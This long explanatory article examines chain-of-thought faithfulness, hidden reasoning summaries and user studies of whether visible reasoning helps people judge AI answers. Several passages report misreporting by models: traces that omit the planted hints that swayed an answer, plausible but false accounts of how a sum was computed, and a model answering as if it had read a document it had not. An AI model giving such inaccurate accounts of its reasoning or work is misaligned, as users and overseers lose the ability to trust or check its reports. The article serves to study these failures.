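The faithfulness rate is the share of those switched answers whose trace acknowledges the hint. In Chen's study, the rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The unfaithful traces were longer than the faithful ones, so a long, careful-looking trace was not evidence of a full account.

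Young used the same six kinds of hint on 498 questions, and every hint pointed to a wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the traces. The table shows its verdicts for eight of the models, along with a cruder count of keywords such as "professor" in the trace and in the final answer.

| Model | Trace acknowledges the hint | Keywords in the trace | Keywords in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
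| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

Someone who reads only the answers from GPT-OSS or Step would rarely learn of the hint. Young interprets the gap between traces and answers as the models suppressing what appears in their traces. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and the prompt asked only for a choice, but either way the reader doesn't learn of the hint.

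Traces acknowledged the hint least often (35.5%) when the prompt claimed that the model had picked the hinted option in an earlier conversation. The rate was 53.9% when a Stanford professor supposedly favoured the option, and 79.4% when the hint came from a stolen answer key. The first two hints are closest to ordinary use, where people bring up an earlier answer or mention an expert's opinion.

A faithfulness rate also doesn't measure how easily hints sway the model. Hints changed Qwen3.5-27B's answer 44.6% of the time on average, compared with 22.4% for Seed-1.6-Flash. Multiplying each rate by that model's share of unacknowledged hints gives roughly 14% for both, so a hint was about equally likely to change either model's answer without being acknowledged in the trace.

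### How solid are these rates?

Faithfulness scores are not very reliable as absolute numbers. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen's study and 74.8% in Young's. Young gives three likely reasons: more explicit hints, possible changes to the hosted model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The scores also depend heavily on who does the judging. Young ran a second classifier, which searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to three other models. It rated 98.9% of Qwen3.5-27B's traces faithful, while Claude Sonnet 4 had rated 68.3% faithful. Much of that gap probably comes from the difference between mentioning a hint and admitting to relying on it.

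In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) are very critical of reading traces as explanations. They cite a warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still a risk.

Young tested several models from early 2026, but nobody outside the companies can run the full test on Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, because neither model returns its trace. Outsiders can test the summary, but if it doesn't mention the hint, they can't tell whether the trace omitted it too.

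### Unfaithful reasoning without planted hints

Omissions also occur with ordinary questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions instead of planting hints. For example, a model may answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", with a plausible argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and something other than the facts probably determined the answer. Reasoning models did better than chat models in this study but were not entirely faithful. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds cases in which the trace contains no false reason but omits an important part of the decision, so a reader couldn't have predicted the model's choice from it.

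Barez and colleagues distinguish these misleading accounts from two milder failures, one of which is silent correction. A model might write that a triangle's longest side is 16, then use the correct value, 13, in the next step without noting the change. The answer is right, but a reader couldn't reach it by following the written steps.

Displayed reasoning can also leave out a shortcut the model used. Researchers who traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model, found that it added 36 and 59 partly by calculation and partly with something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and 60. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying digits, the method taught in school. Readers can use that method to check the sum, but it does not accurately describe how the model added the numbers.

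### Should anyone read a trace as thought?

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) go further in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, arguing that a trace is text that makes a right answer more probable, and that its resemblance to human thinking may be an accident of training on human writing. When R1 writes "aha", for instance, the only certain change is that the text contains another word, and nothing shows that a sudden insight has occurred.

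Their best evidence comes from small models trained on mazes together with the steps of A*, a standard route-finding procedure, so that a program could check every step the models later wrote. Whether the steps were valid was only loosely related to whether the route was correct. The researchers then trained models on mazes paired with steps from a different maze, which made the steps meaningless for the maze being solved. These models found correct routes about as well as models trained on the proper steps. Accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed proper and mismatched steps, which suggests that a consistent pattern mattered more than the steps' meaning.

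They found something similar with Llama and Qwen models that they trained to answer questions. Training on incorrect intermediate steps paired with correct answers gave better results than training on correct steps. Correct steps also didn't guarantee a correct answer.

The length of the reasoning was also a poor guide to difficulty. A model trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long traces for a grid with no walls, where the route is obvious, and still failed. The fact that a model "thought for three minutes" therefore isn't good evidence that the question was hard or that the answer is thorough.

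These experiments show that a trace can help a model without meaning anything to a reader. They don't show that the traces of large commercial models are meaningless, because the researchers deliberately trained the models in the experiments on nonsense or errors. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that some passages may be readable as reasoning, but they argue that users can't rely on this and should check the solution itself.

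### When the answer depends on the written steps

The main reply is that a model can't work out every answer without writing out steps. If the answer depends on intermediate results, as in the multiplication example at the start, the trace has to contain them in some form.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested this on problems that Gemma-2-9B had solved. They changed one written step (a 2 into a 7, for example), deleted everything after it and made the model continue. If the final answer was still right, the model hadn't depended on that step as written.

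| Questions | Accuracy without planted errors | Planted error led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On the easy problems, the model nearly always reached the right answer anyway, usually without mentioning the error. The three rows aren't quite comparable, because the school problems had altered numbers and the others had misleading statements. So the researchers also tried misleading statements on the school problems (6.5% wrong) and altered numbers on a harder set of arithmetic problems (64.5% wrong). Difficulty mattered far more than the type of error.

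All three models in the study have 9 billion parameters or fewer. The only one trained to reason, a small version of R1, followed planted errors much less often than the other two. That may be because it checks its work, in which case ignoring an error is a good sign and doesn't show that the displayed reasoning had no effect on the answer.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested larger models in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. It gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and a large Qwen model math problems that they had failed ten times out of ten. Each problem now came with a clue, so a right answer meant that the model had used it. Some clues gave the answer directly. Others took work, such as an email in which the reader had to solve a brainteaser and add 4 to the result.

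Of the 21,272 runs in which the clue was too complex to use without written reasoning, METR found only three where the trace might have neither shown the main steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is looser than the hint test's, because showing the steps is enough. METR gives the example of a trace that works out 7 + 8 × 2 correctly but says the sum came from a dream. The models didn't reliably acknowledge the clue, even when it was complex. METR also used a rather unnatural prompt to get them to use the clues at all.

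These results fit with the hint tests. Copying "the answer is C" from a prompt takes no working, so a model can do it without mentioning it in the trace, but it mostly has to write out a ten-step calculation. A trace is therefore likely to contain the arithmetic behind a refund and much less likely to show that a customer's confident tone swayed the decision.

Even when a model needs its reasoning trace to reach an answer, the trace can contain padding. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. Checks that appear late in a trace may therefore have had no chance of changing the answer.

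### Why developers show summaries

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gave several reasons for hiding o1's trace. The company hoped to monitor the trace for signs of trouble, such as manipulation of the user. That required leaving the text unpolished, and OpenAI didn't want users to see it in that form. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. It acknowledged that hiding the trace had disadvantages, and said it tried to make up for them by training the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

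Competition has since become the most prominent reason. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says the company encrypts Claude's reasoning to prevent distillation. A rival model trained on that reasoning could gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards against misuse such as cyberattacks. Anthropic adds that the reasoning can contain private information. Encryption hides it from anyone who inspects a transcript. On several newer models, only the account that created the reasoning or a linked account can use it, which helps protect it if a transcript is shared or leaked.

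Summaries may also help readers. The programmer Armin Ronacher regrets that companies hide traces, but he notes in *What Is Reasoning* (2026) that the traces of open models can be long and confusing, which is probably a good reason to keep them separate from what users normally see.

Critics of hidden reasoning object mainly that they can no longer find out what went wrong. Willison called o1's hidden reasoning a big step backwards for developers because they could run a complex prompt without seeing how the model had handled it. Complaints grew when Google replaced its Gemini models' raw thoughts with summaries. One developer quoted in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* said they could no longer diagnose problems accurately.

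In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, another user said they had often noticed in the raw text that the model had subtly misunderstood a request. Sometimes it had failed to read a document but answered as if it had. The user could no longer see this in the summaries, which had lines such as "I am completing this task". Google conceded in the same thread that developers had a good case, and suggested that raw thoughts might one day become a critical requirement for AI systems.

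### What a summary can lose

Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, but gives no measurements. The one direct comparison, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), found that Claude's summaries were about a fifth as long as the hidden reasoning, and that the summary for one mathematics problem kept only remarks about the format of the answer.

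A reader can't tell what a summary leaves out. A fifth of the trace may be enough if the rest is repetition and dead ends, but a summary without any doubts could come from a trace without doubts or from one full of them. OpenAI's o3 sometimes returned no summary at all, particularly when the request included tools, according to a reply in *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on the company's forum.

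Claude's summaries also don't affect its answers, because the model that does the reasoning never receives them. A mistake in a summary may come from the separate model that wrote it, so the answer may still be correct.

### What can a user conclude?

Displayed reasoning is most useful for finding details to check. It often contains a date, a rule or an assumption that the answer leaves out, and the user can compare each with a source.

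| What the user sees | What to do |
|---|---|
| A specific figure, date or rule | Compare it with the source |
| An assumption that nobody stated | Correct it and ask again |
| A step that contradicts the answer | Recheck the answer, which may still be right |
| A statement that the model ran a search or a test | Look for it in the software's own log |
| No mention of a suggestion made in the prompt | Conclude nothing, and ask again without the suggestion |

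The log deserves more trust than the reasoning because the software around the model writes the log when a tool runs. Kambhampati and colleagues also exclude tool calls from their criticism because the calls have effects outside the model.

Users can run a simple hint test by asking again without the suggestion, even when the trace is hidden. The shop could send the lamp request five times with the customer's remark about staff and five times without it, each in a separate conversation. If the assistant accepts the return every time with the remark and never without it, the remark almost certainly changed the answer, whatever the summary contains. Three acceptances with the remark and two without would prove nothing, because answers vary between runs.

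Finding no mistake in the reasoning is weak evidence that the answer is right. The reader may have seen only a fifth of the text, and valid reasoning can start from an outdated policy. Fluent reasoning can also persuade people without helping them judge the answer; *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) calls traces persuasive but not informative. If a customer disputes a refusal, the shop should justify it with the delivery date and the policy rule, which staff can verify, rather than with the assistant's summary of its reasoning.

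## Does seeing the reasoning help people judge the answer?

Seeing a model's reasoning usually makes people accept its answers more often, but only sometimes helps them tell right answers from wrong ones. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, found that people followed an AI's hiring advice more often when they could read its reasoning, even though they knew the AI lacked an important fact. But in an experiment with law school admission questions, people who read the model's explanations followed more right answers and corrected more wrong ones. This seems to depend largely on whether readers can check the steps themselves. Many of the experiments are small, and they used models released in 2025 or earlier.

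### What counts as help?

Appropriate reliance means accepting a model's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) names the four possible outcomes when a person makes a yes-or-no decision with AI advice:

| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person follows it | Correct adherence | Detrimental adherence |
| The person overrides it | Detrimental overriding | Corrective overriding |

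Detrimental adherence, or overreliance, means accepting wrong answers. A reader can avoid it by rejecting everything, so a fair test has to measure how people respond to both right and wrong answers. If people accept a share $a$ of the right answers and a share $b$ of the wrong ones, the gap $a-b$ measures discrimination, which is how well they tell the two apart. The gap is 0 for someone who accepts everything or tosses a coin, and 100 percentage points for a perfect judge.

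The share of correct verdicts is a less reliable measure, because it also depends on how often the model is right. If that share is $\pi$, then

$$\text{correct verdicts} = \pi a + (1-\pi)(1-b)$$

Suppose an explanation raises acceptance of right answers from 70% to 80% and of wrong answers from 50% to 60%. The gap stays at 20 points, so readers are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, readers judge 60% of its answers correctly with or without the explanation. If it is right 90% of the time, the explanation raises that figure from 68% to 76%, because most of the extra answers they accept are right. Blind trust in a good model can therefore look like good judgement, even though readers accept more of the model's mistakes.

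Asking people how much they trust a model also doesn't settle whether seeing its reasoning helps them judge the answer. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a personal problem with a chatbot. Some of them saw a "thinking" panel for five seconds before its reply, with a statement such as an aim to give expert, evidence-based guidance. They described this chatbot as trustworthy and competent. The researchers generated the advice in the same way for everyone, so the panel was no evidence of the advice's quality.

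### When the reader knows something the model doesn't

Chen and colleagues had 752 people act as hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A formula that gave most weight to personality fit determined the right decisions. Participants saw ten past decisions to learn from. For each new candidate, they first decided alone, then saw a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro and decided again. They earned money for every correct decision.

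In the first 20 rounds, neither the people nor the model knew the personality rating. In the next 20, only the people saw it, and the researchers told them so. One group saw only the words "AI is thinking". A second saw a brief version of the model's reasoning, and a third saw an extensive version that reached the same recommendation in three ways.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
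|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI before people saw the extra fact | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI once they saw it | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from the extra fact | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

The extra fact made all three groups more accurate and less likely to follow the AI. But the groups that saw reasoning moved away from the AI's advice less, and gained less accuracy, than the group that saw none.

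The effect is fairly small, since a loss of 3.2 points comes to about two thirds of a decision over 20 candidates. Some of it may also be due to higher initial accuracy. The gain is the difference in accuracy between the two phases, so people who start higher gain less even if they end up equally accurate. Chen's group reports that displayed reasoning modestly improved accuracy when people and the model had the same information.

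The experiment is still a useful warning because it included two plausible safeguards. People made their own decision before they saw the AI's, and they knew which fact the AI lacked. Shortening the reasoning didn't help either, since the brief version raised agreement about as much as the extensive one.

Staff who review the returns assistant's decisions could be in the same position. An employee may see that a returned kettle has a dent the customer never mentioned. It would be safer to add the dent to the request and run it again than to read a persuasive argument for a refund that leaves it out.

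### Are traces persuasive but not informative?

Palod and colleagues wanted participants who had some background knowledge but couldn't easily solve the problems themselves, so they recruited high school graduates. Each person judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Four of the answers were correct. Each person saw the answers in one of five forms, with 25 people per form, and earned 25 cents for each correct verdict.

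The one-sided explanation argued that the answer was right, and the two-sided one argued both for and against it. A different DeepSeek model wrote both after R1 had answered. The last column of the table subtracts the second from the first.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
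| Answer and one-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Answer and two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |
| Answer and full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |

These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces are persuasive but not informative, and that only the two-sided explanation made people better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the trace accepted many more right answers than those who saw the answer alone, and about the same share of wrong ones. The gap between the shares of right and wrong answers they accepted is the largest in the table, though only by 0.2 points. People who saw the summary also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than those who saw the answer alone.

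With the trace, people accepted about seven percentage points more of the right answers than with the two-sided explanation, but also about seven points more of the wrong ones, so the gap between the two acceptance rates was nearly the same. When half the answers are wrong, as in this test, the trace and the two-sided explanation are about equally good if accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one. If accepting a wrong answer is worse, the two-sided explanation is better.

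The sample is too small to estimate these percentages precisely. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so its standard error is about five points. The standard error is about seven points for a gap between two percentages, and nearly ten for the difference between two gaps. The trace's advantage over the answer alone is 14.8 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −4 to +34. These error estimates treat the judgements as independent, although each person made eight. The experiment would have needed about 80 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of that size.

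The experiment also doesn't firmly establish that traces are persuasive. People accepted 64.5% of all answers when they saw the trace and 57.3% when they saw only the answer, but a difference of seven points could easily be chance in a sample this small. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether traces mislead people or help them.

Whether the trace helps may depend on whether people already know how to solve the problem. When they said they didn't know how, 46.7% of their verdicts were correct with the answer alone and 58.9% with the trace. When they said they knew the answer immediately, 80.0% were correct with the answer alone and 63.6% with the trace. A long trace may distract people who could have judged the answer without it, but these figures come from very few judgements.

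People's ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to how well they judged the answers. They rated the one-sided explanation helpful 83.0% of the time for understanding how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the trace, even though the trace was the only text R1 wrote while working out its answer.

People accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful, but only 55.8% of their verdicts were correct. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of the answers, and 66.7% of their verdicts were correct. Most of the answers in the second group were wrong, so a trace that a reader can't follow may be a reason to doubt the answer.

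### Length, tone and layout

The best-known result on length comes from older chat models. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o were right. When people saw the models' usual explanations, their estimates had an AUROC of about 0.6, only slightly better than guessing, while the models' own token probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78.

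A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest stated only the model's confidence, in about nine words. Long explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at spotting the wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word statements.

This is consistent with the hiring experiment, where extensive reasoning was no more persuasive than brief reasoning. Even the brief version contained a complete argument for the recommendation. Giving an argument at all may matter more than making it longer.

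Steyvers and colleagues also kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's token probability, such as "I am not sure" when the probability was low. People's confidence was then better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This method requires a good measure of the model's confidence, and token probabilities are a much worse measure for models that reason before they answer.

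A larger experiment also found that written explanations increased reliance without improving accuracy. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. GPT-4o supplied a prediction, either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than without one. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, and accuracy didn't change significantly.

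The extremely persuasive style didn't raise reliance further and made people slower to decide. GPT-4o is an old model, but after running the same prompts on newer ones and comparing the texts, the researchers don't expect very different results.

A confident tone can also make people less likely to look for mistakes. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each saw one moral judgement with a picture, a short scenario and a model's step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and gave the rest a contradiction, an invented detail or an omission. They also varied the tone with words such as "perhaps" or "definitely". People reported an error in 50.4% of cases with a hedged tone, 47.0% with a neutral one and 40.5% with a confident one. Their agreement with the judgement and their trust in the system barely changed with tone.

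Park and colleagues call this a drop in error detection, but the percentages seem to include reasoning with no errors. They average 46%, which falls between the roughly 58% of flawed cases and the 15.5% of flawless ones in which people reported an error. A confident tone therefore made people report fewer errors overall, and some of the reports it prevented would have been false alarms. The effect was strongest for omissions, so part of it probably came from people checking less carefully.

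The layout of the reasoning also matters, and people don't always prefer the one that helps them most. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, with errors planted in some of it. The problems covered arithmetic, logic and facts. The table shows three of the formats. A false alarm means reporting an error in correct reasoning.

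| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms | Found the step with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan first, then the solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |

Each person checked one problem in all six formats, so there were only about 50 judgements per format, split between correct and flawed reasoning. The difference in false alarms between the first two rows is probably just two people raising one versus five. The difference in finding the faulty step is much harder to attribute to chance. Still, one problem per person is a narrow basis for choosing a format, and all the reasoning came from one model.

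### An experiment where explanations helped

The strongest result in favour of explanations comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 university students ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 had got six right and four wrong. Each group of 20 students saw ChatGPT-5's answers in a different form. To correct a wrong answer, students had to reject it and choose the right option.

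| What students saw | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and the model's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the students who saw the model's explanations did better than the model, which was right 60% of the time. They scored 24 points higher than the group that saw only the answers, with 16 points coming from following more right answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. So the explanations did more than make students agree with the model more often. But the students still left more than half of the model's mistakes uncorrected.

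(The paper reports the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for corrected answers, so one of them may be a copying error. The difference in accuracy is large enough that this hardly matters.)

Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people work out which shapes complete a pattern. They gave 100 students ten puzzles each. For students who had AI help, the AI again got six right and four wrong. Seeing the AI's answer roughly doubled accuracy compared with working alone, but adding an explanation, a heatmap or probabilities made no significant further difference. Students who read the model's explanation corrected 16.2% of its mistakes, while those who saw probabilities corrected 37.5%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

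In a smaller study of the same kind of puzzle, 27 students answered each one three times. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, which was either text or a heatmap. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

One likely reason for the different results is that an LSAT question and its explanation are both in words, so a student can compare a claim in the explanation with a sentence in the question. Readers have to translate a verbal explanation of a visual pattern back into shapes, which takes effort and can introduce mistakes.

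But the explanations may also have differed in quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote the puzzle explanations, solved only 10 of the 16 puzzles in the smaller study, and the researchers sometimes had to tell it how many shapes there were. The comparison can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the model.

### Can the reader check the steps?

An explanation can help when checking it is easier than solving the problem. For example, staff can look up a date in the returns assistant's reasoning, but they have little way to check a statement that the customer's story seems credible.

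This distinction fits most of the results. People were good at finding errors in arithmetic and logic problems with plain steps. In a small test of a display tool, *ReTrace* (2025), people who saw only the raw trace got 17 of 18 judgements right, because the answers were easy to verify. The explanations didn't help people predict a student's grade or a stranger's income, where even flawless reasoning from the available facts can lead to the wrong answer. However, none of these experiments varied only how easy the steps were to check, so this account of the results is plausible but untested.

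Checking steps also has a limit, because readers can inspect only the steps they are shown. In the experiment with moral judgements, people reported an error in 69.0% of cases with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4% of those with an omission. People who missed an error of any kind trusted the model almost as much as people who saw reasoning without errors. Park and colleagues also examined unaltered reasoning from six models and found that omissions were the most common flaw.

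Asking another model to look for omissions only partly solves this. The six models caught 30 to 68% of the omissions. Asking specifically about missing premises raised detection to 90%, but it also caused false alarms on half of the flawless reasoning. For a routine decision, a checklist of facts that the reasoning must mention would probably work better. The shop's list could include the delivery date, the item's condition and the policy rule.

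Checking whether a step is correct is also different from working out how the model used it. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) removed one sentence at a time from DeepSeek-R1's and Qwen3's reasoning on simple mathematics problems and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the meaning changed, the later sentence had depended on the missing one. The researchers then asked 80 people with university degrees to pick which of four earlier sentences a later sentence depended on.

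People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Even on the questions where they agreed most, the most popular choice was right only about 40% of the time.

In one example, a remark about breaking the problem down step by step determined a later sentence in the trace, while the sentence with the relevant numbers did not. Few readers would guess this, which shows that people can't reconstruct a model's process by reading its trace, although they can still check its arithmetic.

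### Do experts judge better?

Experts should have an advantage because they can check more of the steps. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They had 101 American radiologists each diagnose 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

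Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the model's diagnosis with little or no explanation. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors.

The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis, so the doctors who saw its reasoning also got more accurate advice. Reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. But it had no significant effect when they compared only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. They point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where AI support made the most difference.

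When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, doctors who saw the reasoning followed it 30.4% of the time. Those who saw the plain diagnosis followed it 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the little explanation it contained was correct. These figures give no sign that the reasoning made doctors better at rejecting mistakes, so much of the benefit may have come from better advice and from doctors accepting it when it was right.

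The list of alternatives did worst on this measure, although listing several diagnoses is standard medical practice. Doctors who saw the list followed a wrong first choice 63 to 80% of the time. Each diagnosis on the list came with a reason in its favour, whereas the two-sided explanations in the exam experiment also included reasons against the answer. This difference may matter, but nobody has tested both formats on the same task.

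Radiologists resisted most of the wrong diagnoses in the other two formats, which fits the idea that expertise protects people, though it may not protect them from every kind of explanation. Chen and colleagues suggest that experts could be more confident in their own knowledge than the people in the hiring experiment, but also more easily swayed by reasoning that uses their field's technical language.

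### What people do in real conversations

In most of these experiments, people had to judge every answer, whereas ordinary users can continue a conversation without doing so. Several experiments also paid people for judging correctly. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied what users wrote after 489,283 responses in ShareChat and WildChat, two public collections of conversations that run to 2025. In 368,644 cases, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. A language model classified these replies as accepting the answer, checking it ("Are you sure?") or challenging it with an objection or correction.

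Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these replies and continued without visibly questioning it in the rest. The figure doesn't measure blind trust, because some users may have looked the answer up elsewhere and many of the answers were presumably right. It does suggest that experiments make people more attentive to errors than they normally are.

Visible reasoning had no consistent link with how users questioned an answer. When reasoning was visible, users leaned towards challenging the answer in ShareChat and towards checking it in WildChat. The two collections contain different models, users and export formats. Biswas and Lin didn't record whether answers were right, so neither pattern shows that the reasoning helped users notice mistakes.

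A conversation's topic predicted users' reactions slightly better than features of the response such as hedging, links or visible reasoning, though neither predicted them well. Users questioned responses unusually often in 14.0% of conversations about technical help but only 5.2% of those about writing. This fits the idea that people question what they can check, since a failed repair or an error message immediately shows that the advice was wrong.

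For many other claims, the responses gave users little to check. They referred to research, experts or another outside authority in 31.9% of cases but included a web address in only 1.33%. The program that detected these references by their wording made a fair number of mistakes, but after correction for those mistakes, the references were still about 16 times as common as web addresses.

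## How should an interface show reasoning, delay and doubt?

An interface for a reasoning model should make the facts behind an answer easy to check and express doubt by pointing to the specific uncertain fact. In an experiment with 210 people, a precise description of what the model had done cut acceptance of its mistakes from 78% to 57%, and people still accepted nearly as many of its correct moves. Hedges such as "I'm not sure" helped only when researchers who knew the answers placed them on mistakes. Redesigned displays of reasoning have made people feel better informed, but no test of the four prototypes below found that people judged answers more accurately. Those tests had 16 to 80 participants, so advice based on them is tentative.

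### What ChatGPT displays

ChatGPT users on the web set the amount of thinking with a control in the message box. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, the levels, in ascending order, are Instant, Medium, High and Extra High, and some users also have Pro. People on the Free and Go plans can choose Think for harder questions.

Changing the level on what looks like an effort scale can also change the model. With GPT-6 selected, OpenAI uses GPT-6 Sol for every level up to Extra High and GPT-6 Astra for Pro. Think uses GPT-5.6 Luna. For business customers, OpenAI notes that the model behind Instant can change as newer ones arrive. Advice to "set it to High" doesn't identify which model will answer.

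ChatGPT has also chosen the mode for the user. In the GPT-5.5 version, Instant could pass a request to Thinking, and users could turn this switching off. TechRadar reported that it was on by default. When users picked Thinking themselves, ChatGPT always showed a thinking trace. When Instant passed the request on, OpenAI warned that ChatGPT might not show a trace if the reasoning was brief. A missing trace therefore didn't prove that the model had answered without reasoning.

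The tone of an answer isn't a reliable clue to which mode produced it either. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol, it wanted higher effort to feel like extra time rather than a different mode. That makes the product more pleasant to use but removes one sign of the mode. A small label on each answer showing the model, the effort level and whether the model reasoned would be an easy fix, although none of the experiments below tested one.

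### Do redesigned reasoning displays help?

Chat products usually put the reasoning summary in a collapsed panel, and many people never open it. Pang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Reasoning*, designed Hippo, a University of Washington prototype, to get people more involved. Of the 16 people who tested it, 11 normally read a model's reasoning rarely or never. Hippo arranges DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as a tree of topics, which users can edit, delete or extend before the model writes its answer. It also pauses with a question for the user when the reasoning depends on something only they know, such as a travel budget.

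Each participant tried Hippo on one ethical dilemma and an editable plain-text version on another. One dilemma was whether to step in when ageing parents can no longer manage their money. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their sense of control at an average of 4.19 with plain text and 5.75 with Hippo, and their awareness of the model's assumptions at 4.69 and 6.25. Satisfaction with the answer didn't change significantly. Seven people felt more cautious about the answer with Hippo, and seven felt less so. The dilemmas had no right answer, so the study couldn't measure accuracy.

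Designers can probably learn more from how people used Hippo than from how they rated it. Everyone answered its questions, but people rarely edited the tree unprompted. With plain text, only four typed in their own views or experiences, and one person knew that editing was possible but not where to start. The questions may therefore have mattered more than the tree. An application can ask such questions even when the provider hides the reasoning, as with Claude and GPT-6.2. It shouldn't ask too many, because one participant took repeated requests for confirmation as a sign of a weak model.

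The display tool *ReTrace* outlines R1's reasoning. Another model sorts the trace into phases, such as a first solution and later checks, which users see as expandable blocks or along a timeline. Each of the 18 participants used both displays and the raw text, with a different problem each time. They judged 17 of 18 answers correctly with the blocks, 16 with the timeline and 17 with the raw text, but the problems were too easy for a better display to raise the score.

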